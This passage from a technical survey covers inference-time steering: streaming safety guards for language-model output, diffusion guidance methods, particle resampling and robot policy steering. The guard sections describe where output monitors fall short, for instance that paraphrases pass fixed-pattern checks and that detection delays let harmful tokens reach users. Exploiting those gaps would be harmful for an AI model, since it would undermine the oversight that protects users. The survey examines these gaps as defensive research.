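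The reason is that almost 98% of the unsafe answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without learning to notice a change partway through. Lenin and colleagues added 106,043 answers in matched pairs, and about half of the new unsafe ones began with harmless text. An early attempt raised the score on matched pairs to 88% but improved F1 on six public benchmarks by only 0.16 points. Different models had written the safe and unsafe answers, and the guard had probably learned to tell the models apart. In the final data, the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

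The released guard averages the weights of the early version and one trained further on the pairs. Its benchmark F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. Part of the new training data came from studying errors on those same benchmarks, so the gain on unfamiliar text may be smaller. Averaging also made the guard worse at detecting harm that starts partway through. In an earlier round, the averaged model scored 47.6% on this, compared with 72.6% for the version trained on pairs, though that version's benchmark F1 was almost five points lower.

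*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its guard to forecast instead, scoring a partial text by how harmful its likely continuations are. This score is the text counterpart of the value function, and it lets the guard act before any harmful words appear. But forecasting also makes the guard more prone to the first timing error. While two matched answers are still identical, even a perfect forecast must give them the same score, so the system will stop both or neither.

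### Holding text back until it is checked

A streaming system cannot take back words that the user has read. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026), the system therefore adds each new chunk of text to the text before it, checks the whole, and sends the chunk only if the check passes.

Suppose the rule forbids any text containing both the words "color" and "shape", and the model produces the chunks "color", "s ", "color " and "shape". After the first chunk, the word "color" seems to be present, but the second chunk turns it into "colors", which doesn't match. The third chunk ends with a space, so its "color" can't become another word. The fourth completes the forbidden combination, so the system withholds it and ends the answer. If the next letter had been an "s", the rule would have permitted the text, so even this exact rule can stop a passage too soon.

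Frost proves that a fast version of the check, which saves its progress instead of rereading all the text, always withholds the same chunk as a full reread. Two implementations agreed with full rereading in more than 200,000 test cases. The guarantee covers only fixed patterns of characters, so a paraphrase gets past the check. The check also does nothing about earlier chunks, which the user has already seen.

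Learned guards need a longer delay because they often detect harm some tokens after it begins. If a guard detects harm d tokens after it begins and the system holds back the latest b tokens, the user sees d − b harmful tokens, or none if b is at least d. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer like this where no leakage is acceptable.

*Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a buffer to guard against leaks of private information. A small classifier reads the language model's activations at every token, and the system averages its scores over several tokens to avoid false alarms. Averaging delays detection, so the system keeps the latest tokens hidden. If it detects a leak, it discards those tokens and prompts the model to continue without the private details. Detection was about 97% accurate and took fewer than ten tokens on most of the models tested.

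SentGuard holds back each sentence and checks it while the model writes the next, so the user notices a delay only before the first. If it stops an answer at the second sentence, the user has already seen the first. Across five benchmarks, Yu, Wang and colleagues report that it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe ones.

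## Steering diffusion and flow models with gradients

Guidance can improve a sample during generation, whereas early stopping can only discard a bad one. At every denoising step, guidance nudges the unfinished sample along the gradient of a score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. It therefore needs a scorer with a usable gradient, such as a neural network or a distance.

### Classifier guidance

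Guidance became a standard tool for image generation with the work of Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Suppose a diffusion model has learned from photographs without labels, and someone wants pictures of a chosen class y, such as corgis. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of the next step:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y) = p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · p(y | xₜ₋₁) / p(y | xₜ)

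Conditioning on a label is exact steering with the probability of the label as the value function h. A classifier can estimate that probability if it is trained on noisy images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained one on images at the same noise levels as the diffusion model.

The sampler still has to draw xₜ₋₁ from this distribution, and it cannot try every possible image. The base model draws xₜ₋₁ from a normal distribution with mean m and a small variance δ, whose log-density is −(x − m)²/2δ plus a constant. Over such a short step, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is nearly a straight line with slope g = ∇ log p(y | xₜ). Adding g·(x − m) to the log-density and completing the square gives −(x − m − δg)²/2δ plus another constant, which is the same normal distribution with its mean moved by δg. The guided step is therefore

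xₜ₋₁ = m + s·δ·g + √δ·z

where z is fresh noise and s is the guidance scale, which equals 1 in the derivation. Samplers that add no fresh noise make the equivalent change to the predicted noise, replacing ε̂ with ε̂ − s·σₜ·g.

In theory, s = 1 is the right setting. In early tests with s = 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier assigned the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but the images did not look like that class. Scaling up the gradient fixed this and raised the classifier's probability to nearly 100%.

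Steering also made the images less varied. Dhariwal and Nichol measured its effects with precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates. They also used FID, a statistical distance between the generated and real images that gets worse if images look bad or if whole kinds of image are missing. The results below are for a model that already received the class label as an input.

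| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Multiplying the gradient by s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, but guidance at s = 10 would not sample from the tilted distribution p(x)·p(y | x)ˢ, with λ = s, even if the classifier were perfect. The exact value function for that distribution averages the tenth power of the label's probability over all the possible finished images, whereas guidance takes the tenth power of the average.

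### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, a longer version of a 2021 workshop paper, removed the separate classifier. Training one on noisy images was a nuisance, and they had a deeper worry. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a small change to an image that fools a classifier, and the usual measures of image quality themselves rely on classifiers. Guided images might therefore score well without being better. (The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still calls the added term the adversarial gradient.)

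Their method gets the gradient from the generator. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that image x has label c is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x). A diffusion model's noise prediction, divided by −σₜ, approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. The gradient of log p(c | xₜ) is therefore about −(ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ))/σₜ, where ε(xₜ, c) is the prediction with the label and ε(xₜ) the prediction without it. Adding this gradient with strength w gives

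ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(xₜ, c) − w·ε(xₜ)

One network can make both predictions if the developers blank out the label in 10% to 20% of the training examples. Other papers, such as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the guidance scale as s = 1 + w, so a scale of 1 means no extra guidance. The label can also be a text prompt. Replacing the blank label with an unwanted concept pushes the image away from that concept, and several safety methods build on this.

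On 128 × 128 ImageNet images, FID improved from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at w = 0.3, then worsened to 21.5 at w = 4. The strongly guided images were individually convincing but less varied, and often had saturated colors. Ho and Salimans could rule out an attack on a classifier as the explanation for the gains, since their method uses no classifier gradient. When they halved the number of steps to offset running the network twice per step, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of classifier guidance.

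Classifier-free guidance works only for conditions that the model saw in training, such as labels and captions. To steer toward a new score, such as a prediction of human ratings or the distance to an obstacle, the sampler needs a gradient from outside the model.

### Scoring a few predicted outcomes

For a general score r, Uehara and colleagues derive the same guided step with ∇ log h(xₜ) in place of g. Developers can train a network to predict h from many saved runs, but each new score then needs new training. The usual shortcut is to score the clean estimate, or to draw k random predictions of the finished sample, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᵏ⁾, and average over them:

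ĥ(xₜ) = (1/k)·Σ exp(λ·r(x⁽ⁱ⁾))

This is the plug-in approximation. Each predicted outcome requires its own short run, and the gradient has to pass back through that run, so k is usually small.

With a single sampled outcome, the logarithm in ∇ log ĥ cancels the exponential and leaves the gradient of λ·r(x⁽¹⁾). Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the randomness of individual draws averages out as the sampling steps get smaller, but a bias remains. The sampler moves toward a higher average r, whereas exact steering follows the average of exp(λr), which gives the best outcomes the most weight.

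### What the shortcut does to a normal distribution

To measure this bias, Dandapanthula and Boffi solved a case simple enough to have an exact answer. The base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and the score is −(x − a)², which peaks at a. Multiplying the base density by exp(−λ(x − a)²) gives another normal distribution. Its mean lies a fraction

2λv / (1 + 2λv)

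of the way from μ to a, and its variance is v/(1 + 2λv).

The single-outcome shortcut also produces a normal distribution, but a different one. Its mean moves by the fraction

2√(λv) · e^(−λv) · ∫ e^(u²) du, with u running from 0 to √(λv)

and its variance is v·e^(−2λv).

When λv = 1, exact tilting moves the mean 2/3 of the way to the peak and leaves 1/3 of the variance. The shortcut moves the mean about 108% of the way, past the peak, and leaves about 14% of the variance. If the base outputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and the peak is at 3, the exact mean is 2 and the shortcut's is 3.23. Stronger guidance widens the relative gap in variance. At λv = 5, exact tilting leaves 9% of the variance and the shortcut leaves about 0.005%, so the shortcut's outputs are nearly identical to one another.

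This over-optimisation comes entirely from the approximation, because here the score is exactly what the user wants and the base model is perfect. With best-of-N, the damage came from outputs that the scorer overrated.

The shortcut's excess push is largest at the start of sampling. The exact push equals the shortcut's push divided by 1 + 2λvₜ, where vₜ is the variance of the finished samples still possible from xₜ. At the start, xₜ does not yet narrow down the finished sample, so vₜ = v, and with λv = 1 the shortcut pushes three times as hard as exact steering. By the end, vₜ = 0 and the two pushes are equal. Exact steering is gentler early on because some of the possible completions will land near the peak without help.

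The sample overshoots because the clean estimate is an average, which lies closer to μ than the point where a sampler without fresh noise would end up. By the time the estimate reaches the peak, the sample is already on course to pass it. These results cover both versions of the shortcut, because in this example a random outcome gives on average the same push as the clean estimate. Flow map reward guidance, a related method, scores the point where the sampler without fresh noise would end up, and it never overshoots. It still shrinks the variance, to 0.2% of the original when v and λ are both 1.

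### Why more outcomes help so little

The approximation becomes exact with infinitely many predicted outcomes, but it improves very slowly as their number, k, grows. If the outcomes are normally distributed, each is the clean estimate plus a random deviation. The outcomes nearest the peak get the most weight, so using k of them can change the push by no more than the most extreme of the k deviations would. That extreme grows only like √(2 log k), as does the highest of many scores in best-of-N. It is about 2.0 standard deviations for k = 8 and 2.9 for k = 64, so eight times the computation raises the limit by 41%.

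Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the same kind of limit for the finished samples. Samples guided with k outcomes differ from samples guided with one by at most a constant times √log k. But the error in the single-outcome push grows without limit, in proportion to the distance between the clean estimate and the peak, so correcting a large error takes exponentially many outcomes.

### Choosing between separate modes

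Many base models have several modes, or separate clusters of likely outputs, such as paths to the left and right of a hand. Exact steering can draw a sample toward a distant mode if outputs there score highly enough. The shortcut relies on predicted outcomes, which usually fall in the mode nearest the current sample, so even very high scores in a distant mode hardly affect it.

Guidance with predicted outcomes fails completely when the score is flat within each mode. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two equally likely modes on either side of zero, with a score of 0 on the right and −R on the left. The tilted distribution puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) on the right, which is 99.3% when λR = 5. Guidance leaves the share at 50% for every k, because a small change to any predicted outcome doesn't change its score, so the gradient is zero. The exact value function does have a slope here, because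 moving the unfinished sample changes how many of its completions end up on each side, but a gradient taken through individual outcomes misses this effect.

Best-of-n, by contrast, picks the right-hand mode with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, as in the earlier example with two equally likely outputs. In a simulation, single guided samples landed in that mode 50.2% of the time and the best of four 93.1%, close to the predicted 93.8%. Guidance didn't help, so ranking unguided samples would have worked equally well. With a mild preference of λR = 1, the mode's target share is only 73%, so the best of four chooses it too often.

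A collision test that returns only "hit" or "miss" is also flat, which is a reason to guide a robot with the distance to an obstacle instead. If the score slopes toward the better mode, guidance moves some samples there, but often too few. Dandapanthula and Boffi also trained a model on points spread evenly over the filled squares of a checkerboard and guided it toward one spot. The total variance should have been 0.46, but it was 1.93 with one predicted outcome and 1.40 with eight, because many samples stayed in distant squares. This shortcut, which makes samples too concentrated within a single mode, can therefore also leave them too spread out when there are many modes.

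### Damping the guidance

Since the shortcut's push is too strong by a known factor in the normal case, one can divide by that factor. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. With t = 1 as pure noise and t = 0 as the finished sample, the strength at time t is

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ), where vₜ = v·t² / (t² + (1 − t)²·v)

When λ and v both equal 1, guidance starts at a third of its full strength, reaches half strength midway and full strength at the end. If the base distribution is normal and equally wide in every direction, this schedule reproduces the tilted distribution exactly, using one predicted outcome and no extra computation.

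Choosing a smaller constant λ does not correct both the mean and the variance. With v = 1 and a target strength of λ = 1, lowering λ to about 0.44 puts the mean in the right place but leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%. Lowering it to 0.55 gives the right variance but moves the mean 77% of the way instead of 67%.

The exact figures, the √log k limit and the damping formula depend on normal distributions, a quadratic score and the special noise schedule that makes a sample's start and finish independent. That schedule needs unlimited noise at the start, so practical samplers use less. With less noise, the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large, which partly offsets the shortcut's bias but cannot restore the exact target. In simulations with tilted, off-center and unequal modes, the shortcut still squeezed samples too tightly and damping still helped. With a two-peaked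 score, damping corrected only part of the error. The result for flat scores is more general, because a score with no gradient gives no push whatever the base model is.

### Results on an image generator

For real images, v is unknown, so the damping must be tuned. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They guided only five of the 28 sampling steps, skipped the noisiest ones, and rescaled each gradient to the same length. The rescaling itself slightly damps the guidance.

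One score rewarded brightness inside a circle at the top right and darkness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance removed the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder and still scored highly. With a score for blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue but left the fox orange. The third score came from ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. When the prompt asked for a picture split between a miner underground and a family dinner above, only damped guidance produced the split.

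Damping looked at least as good as using eight predicted outcomes, with an eighth of the computation per guided step. But this evidence is mostly visual, each condition had four images, and the damping setting varied between prompts.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also ran a quantitative test, using a prompt that described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The score came from a vision-language model's answer to whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. They generated 20 images with each method and report the average probability of "yes".

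| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, one outcome | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, eight outcomes | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance, one outcome | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Ordinary guidance with one outcome lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping reversed the loss, but its lead over no guidance was within the margin of error, and all four methods scored about the same when ranking was applied to 16 images. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds and a guided one 11 to 23, so generating two unguided images took only a little longer than generating one guided image. The better of two unguided images scored 0.86 on average, against 0.83 for one damped image, a difference also within the margin of error. Ranking may suit readable lettering because a small change to the picture seldom determines whether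 a sign is legible.

### When exact tilting is out of reach

Some tilted distributions have no fast sampling algorithm, so a better approximation of h cannot solve the problem in every case. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that the difficulty depends on the shape of the score.

A linear score, r(x) = b·x, is easy. If pₜ is the base model's distribution at noise level t, the gradient for the tilted distribution is

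b/αₜ + ∇ log pₜ(x + σₜ²·b/αₜ)

When the reward is linear in the sample, the sampler only has to shift the base network's input and add a constant to its output, without predicting outcomes. Average blueness, for instance, is linear in an image's pixels, but most image generators work on latents, and it is not linear in those.

Sampling is hard even when the score only penalises the square of a single linear combination of the coordinates. In the proof, the base model sets each of d coordinates to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and the score is a large negative multiple of (w·x)², where w is a list of d whole numbers. An output x gets the highest possible score when w·x = 0, meaning its signs divide the numbers in w into two groups with equal sums. If such divisions exist, they make up more than 99% of the tilted distribution, so a fast and reasonably accurate sampler would almost certainly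 find one. Deciding whether one exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised solution, the result applies to every fast algorithm, including those that resample or rank outputs.

The theorem concerns the worst case and allows exponentially large numbers. It doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those numbers, though Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely. Dandapanthula and Boffi's normal example also used a quadratic penalty as the score, and exact tilting took two lines of algebra there. But the normal distribution has one mode, while the distribution of coin flips has 2ᵈ.

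A sequel, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), extends the easy cases to convex scores that depend on only a few directions. Its algorithm steers exactly toward a mixture of linear scores that covers the target, then filters out the excess with rejection sampling. The running time grows exponentially with the number of directions.

The sequel also shows that some hard cases, including quadratic penalties, become easy under a different measure of closeness to the base model. The algorithm then moves each finished sample to the point with the best score after subtracting a cost for the distance moved, rather than making good outputs more likely. However, the moved samples may no longer resemble anything the base model produces. In one illustration, the base model has modes at −2 and 2, the score peaks at 2, and the rule moves each sample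 x to 1 + x/2. Samples from the left mode land around 0, between the modes, where the base model seldom produces anything. If the two modes were paths to the left and right of a hand, these samples would be paths through the hand.

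## Selecting among unfinished samples, and tests at equal cost

Unlike guidance, selection doesn't need the score's gradient, so it also works with a yes-or-no test. Particle methods run several unfinished samples, called particles, at the same time. At certain steps they score every particle, copy the promising ones and drop the rest, keeping the number of particles constant. Early stopping also drops bad samples but doesn't replace them.

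With enough particles and accurate values, copying reproduces exact steering. In the earlier example, 90% of completions from B are safe, compared with 30% of those from C. Of 1,000 particles, about 500 reach each state. Drawing 1,000 replacements with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 puts about 750 at B and 250 at C, the shares exact steering requires. The method only has to compare the states the particles reached, not every possible next state.

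Repeated selection can also find outputs that best-of-N usually misses. Suppose an image comes out right only if sampling takes the right turn at three points, each with a probability of one in four. The best of four independent samples is right 6% of the time. If a perfect scorer instead checks four particles after each turn and copies those that took the right one, the chance that at least one particle survives is 68% at each turn and 32% over all three, for the same amount of denoising.

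### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their general recipe Feynman-Kac steering. It works as follows:

1. Start k particles from independent noise.
2. Denoise them with the base model until the next checkpoint.
3. Score each particle's clean estimate and turn the score into a weight.
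4. Draw k particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the samples are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

Copies of a particle start out identical and grow apart only if the sampler adds fresh noise at later steps, so a deterministic sampler turns them all into the same image.

For the particles to approach the tilted distribution, the weights along each particle's history must multiply to exp(λr(x₀)). Let r̂ⱼ be the score of the clean estimate at checkpoint j, with r̂₀ = 0. Singhal and colleagues compare three choices of weight:

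- difference: exp(λ(r̂ⱼ − r̂ⱼ₋₁))
- maximum: exp(λ·max(r̂₁, …, r̂ⱼ))
- sum: exp(λ(r̂₁ + … + r̂ⱼ))

The difference weights have the right product because the intermediate scores cancel. With the other two, the finished sample's weight has to divide out all the earlier weights.

Suppose four particles have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 at the first checkpoint, and λ = 2. All three formulas give the same result at this checkpoint.

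| Particle | Score | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 7.39 | 64% | 2.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.72 | 24% | 0.9 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.00 | 9% | 0.3 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.37 | 3% | 0.1 |

Suppose the four draws produce A, A, A and B. By the next checkpoint, the copies of A have scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and B has improved to 1.0. The difference weights depend on the changes (+0.2, 0, −0.2 and +0.5), so B now has the highest chance of being picked on each draw, 46%. The copies of A get less weight because A's high score was already counted when A was drawn three times. The maximum weights count that score again, so B's chance is only 22%.

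In tests on four image generators, the maximum weights produced images that matched their prompts better than the other two did. Difference weights have a weakness when scores have an upper limit, because they favor particles whose scores are still rising over those that reached the limit early and cannot improve.

As the number of particles grows, the results converge to the tilted distribution even if the intermediate scores are poor forecasts, though poor forecasts waste particles. Guidance with a fixed number of predicted outcomes, by contrast, stays biased. The convergence guarantee means little in practice, since most of the tests used only four particles and returned the best one.

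### Loss of diversity

Repeated copying soon fills the population with particles descended from the same few ancestors. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 10 in most of their image tests, and at that strength A would take all four places in the example 97% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the distance between the four finished images was about three quarters smaller than between independent samples, as measured with an image-recognition network. Resampling also can't recover a dropped particle, unlike text-generation methods that backtrack.

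In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) counted how many of four starting particles still had descendants at the end of a run. With their own resampling method, the average was 2.59 at λ = 1 and 1.17 at λ = 10.

A common remedy is to resample only when the weights are very unequal. If w₁ to w_k are the chances per draw, the effective sample size is

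1 / (w₁² + … + w_k²)

The effective sample size equals k when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. The usual rule is to resample only when it falls below k/2. In the example, it is 2.1 at the first checkpoint, so this rule would have kept all four particles at that point.

### Pulling every particle toward the best

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, avoid copying altogether. At each guided step, their method finds the particle whose clean estimate has the highest score. The leader carries on as usual. For every other particle i, the method replaces the clean estimate x̂ᵢ with

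x̂ᵢ + s·(x̂_best − x̂ᵢ)

and the sampler takes its normal step from there. With s = 1, every particle heads for the leader's predicted image. Kim and colleagues used s = 6 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which aims far beyond it, but they guided only four of the 100 steps, and a particle covers little of the distance in one step. The four images therefore stay different, though less so than independent samples. At s = 10, colors became oversaturated and the images matched their prompts less well.

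The method needs no gradient from the scorer and no extra runs of the denoising network. It depends only on which particle scores best, not by how much. Kim and colleagues show that it corresponds to a sample-based approximation of tilting as λ goes to infinity.

The timing of guidance matters because early estimates of the clean image are unreliable and the layout is already fixed late in sampling. Kim and colleagues compared guidance windows using two scores, ImageReward and GenEval. ImageReward, the model of human preferences, also selected the leader. GenEval is a benchmark of 553 prompts that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. With guidance from step 40, the best of four images improved from 0.71 to 0.88 on ImageReward and from 53.2% to 55.9% on GenEval. With guidance from step 80, ImageReward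 rose almost as much, to 0.87, but GenEval fell slightly, to 52.8%. Guidance that started this late could no longer move or add objects.

### The score being optimised and other scores

Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward to steer four image generators, with four particles. They compared the best particle with the best of four independent images, so both methods made the same number of denoiser calls.

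| Model | ImageReward, best of 4 | ImageReward, steered | GenEval, one image | GenEval, best of 4 | GenEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 44.1% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 44.8% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 51.0% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| SDXL | 0.87 → 1.24 | 1.30 | 55.7% | 63.5% | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from having four images to choose from. On SDXL, a single image had an ImageReward score of 0.87. Ranking alone raised the score by 0.37, and steering added another 0.06. Across the four models, ranking raised GenEval by 8 to 11 points, and steering added 0.3 to 2.2 points. Each GenEval score is based on one image for each of 553 prompts, so chance alone can move it by about two points.

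Later tests of the same comparison found that neither method consistently led on GenEval. Gourabathina and colleagues found that Feynman-Kac steering scored 0.9 points below best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.6 points below on SDXL. Kim and colleagues, using a sampler that adds noise, found steering 0.4 points ahead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.3 points behind on SDXL. With equal numbers of denoiser calls, the two methods therefore score about the same on GenEval, even where steering scores clearly higher on ImageReward.

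Gradient guidance improves the reward being optimized more than it improves GenEval. When Singhal and colleagues guided single images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward's gradient, the ImageReward score rose from 0.19 to 0.67, but GenEval rose only from 44% to 45%, and the time per image rose from 2.4 to 20 seconds. Sampling with four particles and no gradients took 8.1 seconds and reached 0.90 on ImageReward and 54% on GenEval.

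Best-of-N Guidance ranked first, counting ties, in 29 of 36 comparisons with best-of-N and Feynman-Kac steering. The comparisons covered two image generators, two samplers, two to four particles and three scores. The method came first in 11 of 12 comparisons on ImageReward, which it optimises, and in all 12 on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, though three of those were ties. It came first in only six of 12 on GenEval. It beat best-of-N in all six GenEval comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but in only two of six on SDXL.

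Many of these comparisons put resampling at a disadvantage. Half used a deterministic sampler, which turns copied particles into duplicate images. With two particles, resampling and best-of-N gave identical results, probably because the effective sample size can never fall below one, so the usual rule never triggers resampling. In the 12 comparisons with fresh noise and at least three particles, Best-of-N Guidance still ranked first in 10, again counting ties.

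The choice of scorer also matters. When Kim and colleagues optimised HPSv3, another model of human preferences, resampling scored 7.42, Best-of-N Guidance 7.31 and best-of-N 7.29. On GenEval, Best-of-N Guidance was slightly behind the other two.

The ranking changes again if the user wants all four images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score was 0.00 for independent images, 0.51 with Best-of-N Guidance and 0.64 with resampling. But resampling halved the images' diversity, while Best-of-N Guidance reduced it by 28%.

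### When good outputs are rare

Steering has a much larger advantage when the base model rarely produces outputs that score highly. Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model toward toxic language, which developers need to test safeguards. The toxicity classifier used for steering flagged 0.3% of the base model's texts, 3.7% with best-of-8 and 53% with eight steered particles. A second classifier, not used for steering, flagged 11% with best-of-8 and 48% with steering, so the gain was not just over-optimisation against the first classifier.

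Both methods made the same number of denoiser calls, but steering made about 1,600 scorer calls and best-of-8 made eight. Steering scored four predicted texts per particle at each of its 50 checks. The extra calls take little compute if the scorer is a small classifier, but a lot if it is a large language model.

### A learned critic

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared best-of-N with a different kind of steering. They trained a critic to predict the final reward from a noisy latent, and used its gradient to guide each denoising step, as in classifier guidance. The critic is a copy of the image generator with extra layers.

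The reward was HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, critic guidance alone scored higher than best-of-N. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than best-of-N but higher than particle resampling. Generating several guided images and keeping the best gave the highest score on both Stable Diffusion models.

Liang and colleagues describe the sampling budgets as equal, but critic guidance alone drew one image while best-of-N drew n. That favors best-of-N, although a guided image takes more computation than a plain one because every step also runs the critic forward and backward. The combined method drew n guided images, so it used more computation than best-of-N. The main results measure the reward that the critic learned to predict, and the generators had already been trained to increase that reward, so the results don't show whether people would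 prefer the guided images.

### Denoiser calls, scorer calls and seconds

Gourabathina and colleagues tried to improve the forecasts that resampling relies on. They ran eight independent samples per prompt, ranked them partway through sampling by the ImageReward scores of their clean estimates, and measured what share of the eventual successes on GenEval were in the top four. Random ranking would put 50% there. The share was 54% at step 10 of 100 and 68% at step 80. The image is nearly finished by step 80, so much of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement between ImageReward and GenEval.

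Their method, TRAILMIX, replaces the clean estimate with a preview, a rough finished image made in eight large denoising steps. Previews raised the figure at step 10 from 54% to 62%. TRAILMIX resamples four particles after steps 10 and 80. For each prompt, it also uses the smallest λ that brings the previews' weighted average score up to a target. Prompts that the base model already handles well therefore get little or no steering.

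The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageReward as the scorer. Each denoising step counts as two denoiser calls because of classifier-free guidance.

| Method | Denoiser calls | Scorer calls | Seconds | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 800 | 4 | 7.7 | 53.9% |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 800 | 24 | 8.9 | 53.0% |
| TRAILMIX | 928 | 12 | 9.2 | 56.3% |
| Best-of-8 | 1,600 | 8 | not measured | 56.3% |

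TRAILMIX matched best-of-8 with 42% fewer denoiser calls but 50% more scorer calls. It took 19% longer than best-of-4, which is enough time for best-of-N to generate about one more image. Since four more images added only 2.4 points, TRAILMIX would probably keep a small lead at equal time. On SDXL, its lead over best-of-4 was larger, at 69.4% to 63.0%.

However, these comparisons fix the number of denoising steps at 100, and best-of-N may not need that many. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, best-of-4 scored 54.9% with 50 steps, no worse than with 100. Eight 50-step images take the same 800 denoiser calls as four 100-step images. If best-of-8 also scores no worse at 50 steps than at 100, it would match TRAILMIX with fewer calls. At 50 steps, TRAILMIX no longer beat best-of-4, scoring 54.6% with 32% more denoiser calls.

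Hardware can change the comparison too. Singhal and colleagues report that steering Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles beat a single SDXL image in less time, 9.1 seconds against 11.5, but this required two graphics processors. On one, steering took 17.4 seconds.

Checks during sampling add more time when the scorer is slow. In an image-editing test, Gourabathina and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, as the scorer. Best-of-4 took 8.3 seconds, while TRAILMIX and Feynman-Kac steering each took 12.3 seconds.

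In image generation with SDXL, Qwen2.5-VL also raised best-of-4's GenEval score from 63.0% to 68.3%, nearly as large a gain as TRAILMIX had achieved with ImageReward. With the new scorer, TRAILMIX scored 68.8%, only half a point more than best-of-4, and best-of-8 scored 73.5%.

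## Steering robot policies toward what a user wants

A robot policy trained on varied demonstrations can often do several things in the same scene, such as picking up the left bowl or the right one, and the user may want a specific one. The plan it samples must match that wish and also succeed when the robot carries it out, for example by lifting the bowl without dropping it.

In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early side-by-side comparison of ways to steer a trained policy toward what the user wants without retraining it. The user clicks on a point in the camera image, sketches a path or pushes the arm by hand. For a click or a sketch, a planned path's score is its negative distance from what the user marked. They measured how well the plans matched what the user wanted and, separately, whether the robot avoided collisions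 or completed its task.

They compared six methods:

1. Random sampling draws a plan and ignores the user.
2. Output perturbation overwrites the first part of a finished plan with the user's correction and lets the policy continue from there.
3. Post-hoc ranking is best-of-N, with closeness to the user's input as the score.
4. Biased initialisation starts denoising from a noisy copy of the user's input instead of pure noise.
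5. Guided diffusion applies guidance at every denoising step.
6. Stochastic sampling also applies guidance, but repeats the step several times at each noise level before lowering the noise.

The first three work with any generative policy, while the others need a diffusion sampler.

### Why repeating the steps helps

The ideal result is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probability by a weight for what the user wants, so it is large only where both are large. Suppose a wall separates two corridors, the robot takes each corridor half the time under the base model, and the user clicks on the wall, slightly closer to the right corridor.

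| Path | Base model | User's weight | Product, rescaled | Sum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 50% | 0.1 | 25% | 30% |
| Through the wall | 0% | 0.6 | 0% | 30% |
| Right corridor | 50% | 0.3 | 75% | 40% |

The product favors the corridor nearer the click and never the wall. The sum sends 30% of plans into the wall, because a high value in either column makes the sum high.

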